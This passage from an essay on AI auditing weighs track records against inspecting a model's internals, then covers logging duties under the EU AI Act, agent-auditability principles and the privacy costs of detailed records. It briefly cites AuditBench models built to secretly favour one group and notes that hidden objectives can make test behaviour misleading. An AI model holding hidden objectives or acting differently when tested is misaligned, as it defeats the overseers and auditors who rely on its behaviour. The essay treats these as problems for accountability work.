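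For an auditor, the weakness of this approach is that a record of reliability covers only the kinds of cases people have checked. The AuditBench models that praised only Anthropic researchers could have built an excellent record with everyone else. Knowing that a system is right "most of the time" also does little to reassure an applicant who suspects it got her case wrong.

Auditors still have a strong reason to inspect a system's internals. Creel argues that transparency helps people detect faults, and this matters most when they have no other way to check a result, as is often the case in science. Access to a program's code also improves testing because, according to Kroll and colleagues, testers can see which inputs the program treats differently and choose tests accordingly. But reading code does not guarantee that people will find its faults. The security flaw Heartbleed went unnoticed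 for two years in code that anyone could inspect.

These positions conflict less once it is clear which claim is being audited. Cryptographic commitments and protected records can show that a lender used the same formula for every applicant without revealing the formula. An auditor needs health records from outside the system to judge whether predicted cost is a good measure of medical need. Access to a model's internals matters most when auditors are looking for hidden objectives, because the model's behaviour in tests may be misleading. However, the tools for interpreting those internals are not yet reliable enough to rule out hidden objectives.

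### Duties to keep records

An auditor can do little without records of what the system did. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers.

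The Digital Omnibus postponed all three articles until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 12 does not itself require anyone to give an outsider fingerprints of the logs, so a company could comply and still be able to rewrite them.

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on research priorities and ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the principle of auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering,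 and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent.

The principle is not binding, and many companies could not fully meet it. An airline that rents its model may not have access to the full reasoning it would need to log, and a log alone usually can't show how a document influenced a decision.

### Detailed records and privacy

A record detailed enough for an auditor can harm the people it describes. A refund trace contains personal details and may include the agent's guesses about the customer's honesty. Attackers may want to steal such logs. Kroll and colleagues point out that even the outcome of a decision can be sensitive, because a tax office's choice to audit someone may reveal something about that person's finances.

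Cryptographic commitments can reduce this conflict. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies them to court-ordered surveillance, where the target must not learn of the investigation but the public wants assurance that nobody is abusing the power. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that their behaviour is consistent. They also compute overall statistics together without revealing individual cases to one another. An airline could similarly publish how many refunds its agent refused and prove that the figure matches its sealed records.

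However, someone still has to keep the data behind each commitment. If the airline deletes a customer's data after six months, the commitment remains, but the airline can't open it when she complains in the eighth month. Keeping everything for years would put all customers' privacy at risk for the sake of the few who complain. As a compromise, the airline could give each customer a copy of her record and its key, then delete its own copy once the complaint period ends. She could still prove what the record contained, but an auditor who later suspected that the agent had treated one group of customers worse than another would no longer have the cases to compare.
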